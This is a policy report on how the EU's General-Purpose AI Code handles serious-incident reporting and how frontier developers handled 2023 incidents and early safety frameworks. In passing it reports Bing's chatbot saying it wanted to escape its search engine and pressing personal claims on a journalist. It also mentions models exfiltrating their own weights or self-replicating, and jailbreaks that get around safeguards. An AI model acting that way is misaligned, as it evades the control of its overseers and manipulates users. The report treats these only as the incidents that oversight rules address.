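# How Frontier AI Developers Tracked and Reported Serious Incidents Before the EU General-Purpose AI Code

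## What the EU Code requires when an AI model is involved in serious harm

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, regulates artificial intelligence partly by its use and partly by the capability of the underlying model. The capability rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. A few of these models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, which roughly means that a failure or misuse could damage public health, safety, security or fundamental rights on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In the summer of 2025, models with systemic risk included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

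The AI Office, a body of the European Commission, supervises the companies behind these models. Among other duties, the companies must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Office. Independent experts set out how to do this in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which they submitted to the Commission on 10 July 2025 (CADE, *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*). The rules on incidents are in its Safety and Security chapter, called "the Code" from here on.

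The Code is voluntary. Its chairs describe it as a tool for complying with the Act, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and they wrote it on the assumption that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A company that doesn't sign still has those duties, and the European Commission expects it to explain how it will meet them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to the news site EUbusiness, the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, and models already on the market had until 2 August 2027 to comply.

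### Serious incidents and the duty to report them

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU-law obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

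An incident is serious because of its outcome. The Act does not define "incident" on its own, and the examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) are as ordinary as a misclassification, a drop in accuracy or some downtime. The Commission wrote that draft for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants or scoring credit, and expressly excluded general-purpose models, but it is still a useful official reading of the four outcomes. On this reading, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. The harm can also come about through a person's actions, as when a doctor relies on software that has misread a scan and the patient suffers. Serious harm to health can include a hospital stay or a serious psychological illness. A disruption is irreversible if, for example,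 physical equipment has to be rebuilt or essential records are permanently lost, so a power cut that engineers fix overnight would probably not qualify. The Commission limits the fundamental-rights outcome to large-scale and significant interference, because otherwise authorities would receive reports that need no action from them.

The definition covers AI *systems*, meaning finished products such as chatbots, but these companies provide the *models* inside them, often to thousands of other businesses. The European Commission acknowledges this mismatch in the same draft. For model providers, it points to the Code and to separate guidelines on how it applies the term, and it promises a reporting template.

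Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must do so "without undue delay", to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Under recital 115 in the Act's preamble, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*, the duty arises when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, so it covers harm during training or testing as well as after release. Neither passage contains a deadline in days, a list of what to report or a period for keeping records.

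### Commitment 9 of the Code

Commitment 9 supplies all of these. Its drafters split it into four measures, on finding incidents, recording them, reporting them and keeping the records.

To find incidents, signatories are to consider the Code's methods for monitoring a model after release. They must also check police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. And they must make it easier for users, businesses that build on or modify the model, and other third parties to report incidents, by telling them about any direct reporting channels that exist.

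The second measure lists nine things to track, document and report:

1. when the incident began and ended, approximately if need be;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. which model was involved;
5. what material shows the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response;
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do;
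8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguard that failed or that somebody got around;
9. any patterns from monitoring that plausibly connect to the incident, such as data on near misses.

A company must provide this information only to the best of its knowledge. It notes any missing items in the report, and the level of detail should match the severity of the incident. The Code's glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss does not trigger a report by itself, but is included as background in a report on another event that did cause harm. Near misses can also oblige a company to reassess its safety framework (its published policy on assessing and limiting severe risks).

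The first report covers only items 1 to 7. A company must submit it on time if it has established, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model led to the harm. The deadline depends on the harm. The company has two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health (including mental health), property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The days are counted from when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm. The Code allows an exception in "exceptional circumstances", which the glossary does not define.

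After that the company updates the authorities at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and it sends a final report with all nine items no later than 60 days after resolution. An incident is resolved when the company has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks, so the company's own action starts the 60-day deadline. The company must keep its documentation for at least five years.

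Samwald and colleagues explain in a recital why companies should collect information before an incident happens. Information about the lead-up to a serious incident is often scattered and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company learns of the incident. Tracking, which means finding and keeping information inside the company, is therefore a requirement in its own right. They add in the same recital that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

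### Where the deadlines came from

Most of the time limits come from elsewhere in the Act. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, sets a general limit of 15 days, with shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

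According to its notes, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, March 2025) followed requests from companies and other stakeholders for clearer timelines and for clarity on how much evidence should trigger a report. The draft answered both requests by adapting Article 73 of the AI Act to general-purpose models.

| Harm | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Third draft, March 2025 | Code, July 2025 |
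|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Infringement of EU law affecting people in several member states | 2 days | no separate limit | no separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | no separate limit | 5 days | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days (worded as "grave harm" to physical integrity) | 10 days |
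| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| How long to keep records | no period in this article | 36 months | 5 years |

The five-day limit covers incidents beyond the four outcomes in Article 3(49), which don't include cybersecurity breaches. It applies to cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Exfiltration means that an intruder, or the model itself, moves the weights out of secure storage. The drafters' note gives no separate reason for choosing five days. Recital 115 may be part of the background, since it also calls for protection against model theft and accidental leaks. Five days is longer than the first two deadlines in the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law. According to the European Commission's summary,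 organisations covered by NIS2 have 24 hours to give an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification and one month after that to submit a final report.

Between March and July the drafters kept the reporting deadlines but changed much of the wording around them, which made the duty lighter in some ways and heavier in others. They also lengthened the period for keeping records from 36 months to five years. In the third draft, the five days for reporting a cyber incident ran from awareness of the incident. In the final text they run from awareness of the *model's involvement*, which can come weeks later. The drafters also dropped the word "immediately" from every deadline, though the general commitment keeps "without undue delay". But suspicion now counts for all four deadlines, whereas the March clauses on infrastructure and cybersecurity did not mention it. Every signatory must now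 review outside sources, which the March draft gave only as an example of a suitable method. The trigger also widened from "an incident or malfunction" of the model to its involvement. This probably matters most for misuse, because a model that helps a criminal write working code has not malfunctioned in any ordinary sense.

### An invented cyberattack on the Code's clock

Suppose a criminal group uses a developer's model to write phishing emails and adapt code for breaking into a freight company's network. The group gets in on 9 February 2026 and copies customer records. The freight company notices on 23 February, and newspapers report it three days later. Somebody at the developer reads an article about it, but the article doesn't mention AI, and no deadline is running yet.

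On Monday 2 March, an analyst searching the developer's logs finds accounts whose requests match the code from the break-in. The developer now knows that its model was involved, so the five days begin. The Code sets this deadline in "days" but uses "business days" in its rule on handing safety frameworks to the AI Office. The natural reading is therefore calendar days, which makes the first report due by Saturday 7 March. The report gives the approximate dates, the stolen records and the company that lost them, the sequence from phishing email to copied files, the model's name, and the logs that tie the model to the attack. It also covers the developer's response, which so far is closing the accounts, and may include a recommendation that the authorities warn other freight companies. If the developer doesn't yet know how the group got past the model's safeguards, it can explain that in a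 later report.

If the developer submits the report on 7 March, the first update is due by 4 April and the next by 2 May. On 18 May, the developer finishes the measures it chose in response, such as a new filter for this kind of request and a check for other accounts using the same method. The incident then counts as resolved, and the final report is due by 17 July. That report must contain the root cause analysis and any related patterns, such as two earlier attempts that the safeguards stopped. This final deadline is 137 days after the developer became aware and a little over five months after the break-in. The developer must keep the report until at least July 2031.

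Different facts would have changed the deadline. If the group had permanently destroyed a port's control equipment, the first report would have been due on 4 March. The Code gives no specific instruction for cases where nobody can yet tell whether the damage is permanent, but the European Commission tells providers of high-risk systems to send an initial report in that situation. If the safeguards had blocked the group altogether, the episode would have been a near miss and no report would have been due. If the analyst had never searched the logs, the developer would never have become aware of the incident and no deadline would have started. A developer with poor tracking could therefore have very little to report and still miss no deadlines. To guard against this, the Code requires developers to look at outside sources and keep records in advance, but compliance with these duties is much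 harder to check than the date of a report.

### Reporting, sharing and response

In the example, the developer does several things that people in the field often call by the same name. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* separates them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published the brief on 12 May 2026, ten months after the Code.

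*Incident reporting*, by its definition, is a formal notification to a designated government body that a qualifying incident has occurred. A specific event triggers it, information flows one way, and the law usually requires it, though a company can also report voluntarily. The developer's message of 7 March is an example. *Information sharing* is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It needs no triggering event, runs in several directions and depends heavily on trust. Telling competitors about the group's phishing technique would be information sharing, even if no attack had succeeded. *Incident response* is containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it, often under time pressure. Closing the accounts is an example. A company can be good at one of these without having any process for the others.

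Developers report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, under the Act's confidentiality rules. Commitment 9 does not require them to tell the public.

The Frontier Model Forum also uses its definitions to argue that near misses should usually be shared voluntarily, because broad mandatory triggers would bury the important reports and discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. It adds that deadlines that assume a finished root cause analysis produce premature and unreliable reports. Its members are among the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in narrow rules. The point about deadlines is fair, but it has limited force against the Code, which leaves the root cause analysis out of the first report and lets a company record what it does not yet know. The Code does call for a chain of events within two days in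 the worst infrastructure cases, which may be hard for a company that sees only its own side of an attack.

### The cut-off and the evidence

The dividing line between developers' practices before and after the final Code is 10 July 2025, when the experts delivered it. The line is slightly blurred because the Article 55 duty had been public since 2024, and a draft containing the deadlines was public by March 2025. The drafters had also been holding workshops with the companies, and Oliver and colleagues counted 336 submissions on the second draft alone. A developer that set up an incident process in spring 2025 may therefore have been preparing for the Code.

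Evidence about the earlier period comes in three grades. *Published* evidence is a document that the company released before the cut-off and that anybody can read, such as a safety framework or a postmortem (a written account of an incident's causes and fixes). *Self-described* evidence is a company's own statement of what it does internally, for example in answer to a government's questions, that no outsider has checked. The rest is *unknown*. A published document shows what the company told people, but not whether its account of the causes was right or whether staff followed the procedure in it.

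If a safety framework doesn't mention incident reporting, that is even weaker evidence that the company didn't do it. A company might log every incident carefully under a confidential security manual and never mention it in its framework, which is about severe risks from future models. Before July 2025 it had no particular reason to mention it there. The Code changes this for signatories. Their frameworks must contain a high-level description of the measures they take to reduce systemic risk, and the glossary counts incident reporting (Commitment 9) among those measures, so a signatory's framework from after that date is incomplete if it leaves incident reporting out.

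## How developers handled the incidents of 2023

In 2023 the AI Act was still a draft, and nobody had to report a serious incident involving a general-purpose model. Four of that year's incidents are documented publicly in enough detail to compare: a ChatGPT bug that showed users other people's data, an intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum, the leak of the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, and the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. For each, this section covers who noticed it, what the company recorded, who inside the company heard about it, and who outside heard and after how many days.

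### The ChatGPT bug of 20 March 2023

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI made a change to its servers, and for the next nine hours some ChatGPT users could see other users' data. According to the company's postmortem, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, this data included chat titles and possibly the first message of a new conversation. For paying subscribers, it also included name, email address, payment address, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of the card number.

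The fault was in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI used to fetch user data from a cache (a fast temporary store), and did not involve the language model. The servers reused a pool of connections to the cache. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection and went to the next request sent over it. Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type and the user got an error, but sometimes the type matched and the user saw another user's account details. The 1 a.m. change had caused a spike in cancelled requests.

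A user noticed the problem first and messaged OpenAI at 7:50 a.m., nearly seven hours after the change, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Italian data protection authority's full decision on the case. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline the same day. Its public status log, *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023), labels the event a "full outage", and the later entries cover restoring service and conversation history.

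OpenAI then searched its logs and combined several data sources, and found that payment details might have leaked for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in those nine hours. The OpenAI postmortem lists better logging "to identify when this is happening" among the fixes, which suggests that OpenAI could use its earlier logs to reconstruct this kind of mix-up but not to detect it as it happened. The company could not rule out a few misaddressed emails before 20 March, though it had confirmed none. Who inside OpenAI heard about the bug, and in what order, isn't public. Five points of the company's defence on the breach are redacted in the published Italian decision.

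OpenAI notified the Irish data protection authority on 23 March and told the affected users and the public on 24 March, but the Italian authority learned of the incident from the newspapers.

### A notice on time, to the wrong regulator

The relevant rule was Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It covers personal data breaches, which are security failures that lead to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. A company that learns of a breach must notify the competent national authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the company to tell the people concerned as well. Companies must document every breach, including those they don't have to report, so EU law already required a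 narrow form of tracking.

OpenAI met the 72-hour deadline, but there was a dispute over which authority it should have notified. The company, which was about to open an Irish subsidiary, told the Italian authority that it had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would share the notice with its counterparts. The notice gave the number of potentially affected users in each country, including 440 in Italy. The Italian authority had opened an inquiry because of press reports on the bug, and by 30 March it was also worried about training data and the lack of age checks. That day it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the order on 11 April, subject to conditions.

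The decision of November 2024 depended on when OpenAI gained an establishment in the EU. The GDPR lets a company deal with one lead authority (the "one-stop shop") only if it has such an establishment, and OpenAI had none on 23 March 2023. Its Irish company came into existence the next day, according to the summary of OpenAI's case in Tribunale di Roma (2026), the later court judgment. OpenAI should therefore have notified every national authority whose residents the bug had affected, including Italy's. The authority rated this lapse as minor, taking into account that the bug affected few users, the data was ordinary, OpenAI fixed the bug quickly, and it had at least told a regulator.

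Italy's data protection authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI on 20 December 2024. Only €320,000 of it, about 2%, was for failing to notify the authority of the March 2023 data breach. Another €9 million was for failings over the legal basis for training, transparency and age checks, and €5.68 million was for not carrying out an information campaign as ordered.

OpenAI appealed. The court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 in return for a financial guarantee, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's establishment in Ireland on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, and the court held that the Italian authority should have handed over the file at that point. The Italian authority had argued that it could still rule on violations completed before February 2024, but the judge found no legal basis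 for that distinction. The judge did not consider OpenAI's other grounds, one of which concerned Article 33. As PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out, the court never assessed whether OpenAI had failed to notify, so the annulment does not show that the finding was wrong.

The 72-hour rule did get a regulator a notice with numbers by country within three days, but the handoff from one national authority to the next failed. Reporting to a single body, such as the AI Office, removes much of that problem.

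### The intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024, based on two anonymous sources, and The Star republished the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The sources said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

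It is not known how OpenAI discovered the intrusion or what it logged. Executives told the staff at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also told the board of directors, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser article *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The newspaper story appeared about fifteen months after the staff meeting.

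The two sources also said that the executives saw no need to go public because nobody had stolen information about customers or partners. According to the sources, the executives also assumed that the hacker was acting alone and not for another state, so they did not treat the breach as a national security matter. The first reason is close to the test in data-breach law. The second is a guess about the attacker, and OpenAI made it without asking the FBI, which was in a much better position to check it.

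Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future models at OpenAI, sent the board a memo after the breach, arguing that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from the Chinese government and other adversaries. OpenAI later fired him, and he and the company disagree about why. In the executives' favour, the stolen material may not have been very dangerous in 2023. Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the Times in 2024 that the theft of Anthropic's latest designs would probably not greatly harm society. It is also debatable whether stealing design details without model weights would count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code.

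### The leak of LLaMA's weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. The leak was public from the start, so Meta had little need for a monitoring system to detect it.

Meta told journalists that some people had tried to get around its approval process. It said its approach to releasing models balanced responsibility and openness, and that it would keep sharing them with researchers. It also sent takedown requests to websites that helped people download the weights. It published no postmortem, and there is no public sign that it notified an authority. In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had weighed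 the risks before the release. The next month, Meta made the successor, Llama 2, available for almost anyone to download.

That last step suggests that Meta didn't see the leak as a disaster, but it also shows how much depended on the company's view of its product. Model weights are not personal data in any straightforward sense, so the 72-hour rule gave no basis for requiring a report, and no other rule in Europe or the United States required a developer to tell a government that its weights had leaked. The Code adds a five-day limit for reporting the theft or escape of weights, though a company could still argue that a leak by an approved recipient isn't a cybersecurity breach.

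### Bing's chatbot and the test in India

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. Within days the chatbot was behaving strangely. In the best-known conversation, which Fortune (2023) describes, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the confines of a search engine, that it loved him, and that he was not happily married. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported.

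Others had noticed the problems before Roose. Microsoft had been testing the chatbot in India, and according to Futurism, some testers had described similar problems on the company's public question-and-answer forum by late November 2022, more than two months before the launch. It is unknown whether anyone responsible for safety read the posts. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor (*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*) that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, and that what it learned there had informed the new Bing. In this account, the complaints were feedback on a product in development.

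Microsoft has said that its joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI reviews new models before their first release or later deployment, using processes that date from 2021, and that GPT-4 was among the models reviewed. But Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell the company's directors about the test.

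Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, which draws on a New Yorker investigation, says OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft first denied to the New York Times that the Indian tests had involved GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had.

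Much of this comes second-hand from people who had fallen out with Altman or left the company, but Microsoft's reversal makes the central fact fairly certain. It is unclear whether the people who complained in November 2022 were talking to GPT-4, because Microsoft had also tested older models in India. Either way, the safety board's role was to review models before release, and Microsoft's public description of the board does not cover what should happen when a product team bypasses that review. An OpenAI director learned of this case through a conversation after a meeting.

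### Why a harmful answer was nobody's reportable event

The GDPR requires a breach notice only when a security failure affects personal data, so a company need not file one when its chatbot urges a man to leave his wife. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which can cover false statements about real people. The Italian data protection authority raised this point against ChatGPT before leaving it to the Irish authority. But inaccuracy alone does not trigger the 72-hour deadline for notifying a regulator.

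EU cybersecurity law was also a poor fit for the Bing incident. The NIS Directive of 2016, the predecessor of NIS2, covered online search engines, but its notification duty applied to incidents with a substantial impact on the provision of the service. Bing was still running when its chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him.

The only incident that clearly triggered a reporting duty was unrelated to a language model's behaviour. No such duty applied to the incident in which a model misbehaved publicly, and chatbot developers encountered the same gap again in 2025.

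### Were these data breaches or product faults?

In two cases in 2023, developers explained an incident as a data breach or a product fault. OpenAI apologised in its postmortem for a lapse in privacy and then explained a software bug, and Microsoft described Bing's outbursts as something that testing and feedback would improve.

The other explanations fit less well. OpenAI's executives applied something like a data-breach test to the forum intrusion, but they also considered national security, which belongs to neither category. Meta talked about its release strategy and about people circumventing its approval process, so it treated the leak as a question of access. Microsoft's first public response to the unapproved test in India was a denial, which doesn't explain why the review didn't happen.

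The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that companies followed a procedure and acted within days when they already had one for a breach or a bug. When a company had no procedure, a few executives decided whether to tell anyone, and they had no deadline. This is an outside view, and internal records may have classified the same events quite differently.

| Case | Who noticed | What the company recorded | Who inside heard | Who outside heard, and when |
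|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT bug, 20 March 2023 | A user, nearly seven hours after the faulty change | Logs that identified affected subscribers; a public postmortem | Unknown | Irish authority after 3 days; users and public after 4; no direct notice to the Italian authority |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's forum, early 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Staff in April 2023; board of directors | No police or regulator, as far as is known; public through the press in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff |
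| Leak of LLaMA weights, March 2023 | The public, at once | Unknown; no postmortem | Unknown | Journalists within days; no known notice to an authority |
| Bing chatbot, November 2022 to February 2023 | Testers in India, then users and journalists | Complaints on Microsoft's public forum; internal records unknown | One OpenAI director, informally, about the unapproved test | Public through the press in February 2023, over two months after the first complaints; no known notice to an authority |

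## Incident promises and the first safety frameworks, 2023 to 2024

Four months after the ChatGPT data leak, the White House announced voluntary promises from AI developers, and other governments organised three more rounds of promises within a year. In the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first safety frameworks. The companies made many promises about finding weaknesses in their models but very few about reporting harm the models had caused.

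### Four rounds of promises to governments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises in July 2023, according to *Leading AI Companies Sign US Government Commitment* (2023) from the American standards body ANSI. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments, none of which contains the word "incident". The companies promised to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who find weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour. "Reporting" in this text means either an outsider telling a company about a flaw or a company publishing a description of what a new model can do.

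The commitments were also narrow. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than those already released, which the White House said included GPT-4 and Claude 2. So the promise of bounties didn't cover the chatbots people were using that summer. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff, but not to tell anyone if that protection failed. OpenAI's executives had by then known for at least three months about the intrusion into the company's internal forum, and signing gave them no reason to disclose it. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that eight more companies joined in September.

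The UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its own guidance, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, sorted good practice into nine areas, including a reporting structure for vulnerabilities and the monitoring of misuse. Another area, "responsible capability scaling", means adding safeguards as models become more capable, and it became the core of the safety frameworks. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared company policy with this area of the guidance. The published policies are the companies' own accounts of what they do.

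The G7 countries came closest to asking for incident reports with their October 2023 *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Under the second of its eleven actions, developers should monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and the G7 encourages them to keep "appropriate documentation of reported incidents". Under the fourth, they should work towards "reporting of incidents" among themselves and with governments, civil society and academia.

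That anticipates the Code's rules on tracking and reporting, but a company could satisfy it in almost any way. The G7 didn't define an incident, set a deadline or choose an authority to receive the reports. The explanation under the fourth action lists evaluation reports, security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards, but doesn't mention incidents again. It adds that reporting should protect intellectual property. Developers found the code easy to support. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* backed it and welcomed its extension of the White House promises beyond the United States. According to the UK Government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7 later asked the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, to work out how to monitor the code's use. This led to a questionnaire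 for companies.

The last round of promises came on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including some from China and the Middle East, initially signed the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more had joined by February 2025. The signatories renewed the promises on information sharing and on outside reports of vulnerabilities. They also made new promises to set thresholds for severe risk, to be open about how they manage it and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't sufficiently reduce. Safety frameworks, which a few companies had written on their own initiative, were now expected of the whole industry. The signatories did not promise to notify a government of an incident.

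### Anthropic's promise to tell other laboratories

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and higher levels require stronger protections. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for future models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to replicate themselves without human help.

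Anthropic made taking part in a "vulnerability and incident disclosure process with other labs" a condition for deploying an ASL-3 model. Through this process, it would share information with competitors, not authorities, about national security threats, threats from self-replicating models and the results of red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. This promise was much more direct than anything in the White House text, but Anthropic made it subject to security and legal constraints and did not say what counted as an incident. The drafters may have been thinking mainly of vulnerabilities, because the policy's summary table lists this condition only as "a vulnerability disclosure process".

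Anthropic dropped the promise before it ever applied. All its models were still at ASL-2 when it introduced version 2.0 on 15 October 2024, and the main text of that version has no commitment to disclose incidents to other laboratories (Anthropic, 2024). The plans for ASL-3 that the company posted the same day, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), described a process, then still in development, for sharing threat intelligence with "relevant partners". This was weaker than the original promise because Anthropic called the plans non-binding and because threat intelligence usually means information about attackers and their methods, which is only part of what an incident report would contain.

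Much of the rest of version 1.0 is about reconstructing events later. At ASL-3, Anthropic or its customers would keep the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days in case of an emergency. Anthropic would keep the same records for its internal use of the model and monitor them for abnormal activity, including unexpected attempts by the model to act in the outside world. In the most serious cases of misuse, it would work with law enforcement or national security authorities. Fewer of these measures applied to the models already in use. Users of the Claude website could report harmful output in the product, businesses could report it by email, and a list of security measures included "incident reporting procedures" without further detail.

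Anthropic also promised a detailed postmortem if a model in training passed into the next safety level before the protections were ready, or if a released model proved more capable than the tests had suggested and this created a safety emergency. Both cases involve a failure of testing, and version 1.0 contains no similar promise for harms that the tests were never meant to predict.

Under Version 2.0, the company would write internal procedures for "incident scenarios" and run exercises. The examples are pausing training when a model reaches a capability threshold, responding to a security incident involving model weights, and responding to severe vulnerabilities or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. None of the examples involves someone being harmed through ordinary use of a chatbot. The company also promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity",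 but only when a model needs stronger protection than ASL-2. A test result would trigger that notice, even if no incident had occurred.

Version 2.0 is most thorough on noncompliance reports, which are internal reports that the company has broken its own policy. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. Anthropic tracks and investigates each report, documents any corrective action, and tells the board of directors about substantial cases. It also promised to release information about these reports from time to time. This is close to a complete incident process, but it covers breaches of the policy rather than harm to people.

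When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it disclosed four shortfalls from the policy's first year, an early example of such reporting. All four concerned evaluations, including one round of tests finished three days late and others that left out some basic prompting techniques. Anthropic judged that each posed minimal risk. Publishing them was to its credit, though the shortfalls were minor.

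### OpenAI's safety drills and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI adopted a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). Under the framework, OpenAI would rate each model from "low" to "critical" in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act on its own. It would release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place.

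The main text of OpenAI's framework made no provision for incidents as such, but it did include safety drills. A Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company would call for them, and the framework recommended at least one a year. The drills were meant to give practice in default responses to fast-moving emergencies and to test how well those responses held up under "the pressures of our business or our culture". OpenAI did not promise to publish the results.

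If a severe risk developed quickly, the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, could ask the advisory group for an urgent review, and the group's chair would coordinate an immediate response with the company's leadership. This procedure does not mention anyone outside OpenAI. Elsewhere, the text lists alerting "distribution partners" as a possible way to reduce risk and invites outside auditors and governments to examine models, but it has no provision for notifying an authority after an incident.

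The framework would improve reporting inside the company. The Preparedness team would track observed misuse, use it to update the risk scores, and send a monthly report to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. The directors would receive documentation "without needing to proactively ask". Under this rule, the board might have learned of Microsoft's unapproved test in India, if somebody had classed the test as a matter for the framework.

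Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. The framework defined "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no further precautions, and called for regular tests to give early warning that a model was approaching one. It included no procedure for reporting harm from a released model. The company was still exploring when to alert outside bodies that a model had reached one of its test thresholds.

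### A four-stage plan for incidents after release

On 30 September 2023, eleven days after Anthropic's first policy took effect, O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a plan for handling dangerous behaviour or misuse that a developer discovers only after release. They adapted the plan, set out in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), from the US government's guide to handling computer security incidents. It works only if the developer controls access to the model, so it can't help with models like Llama 2 that anybody can download.

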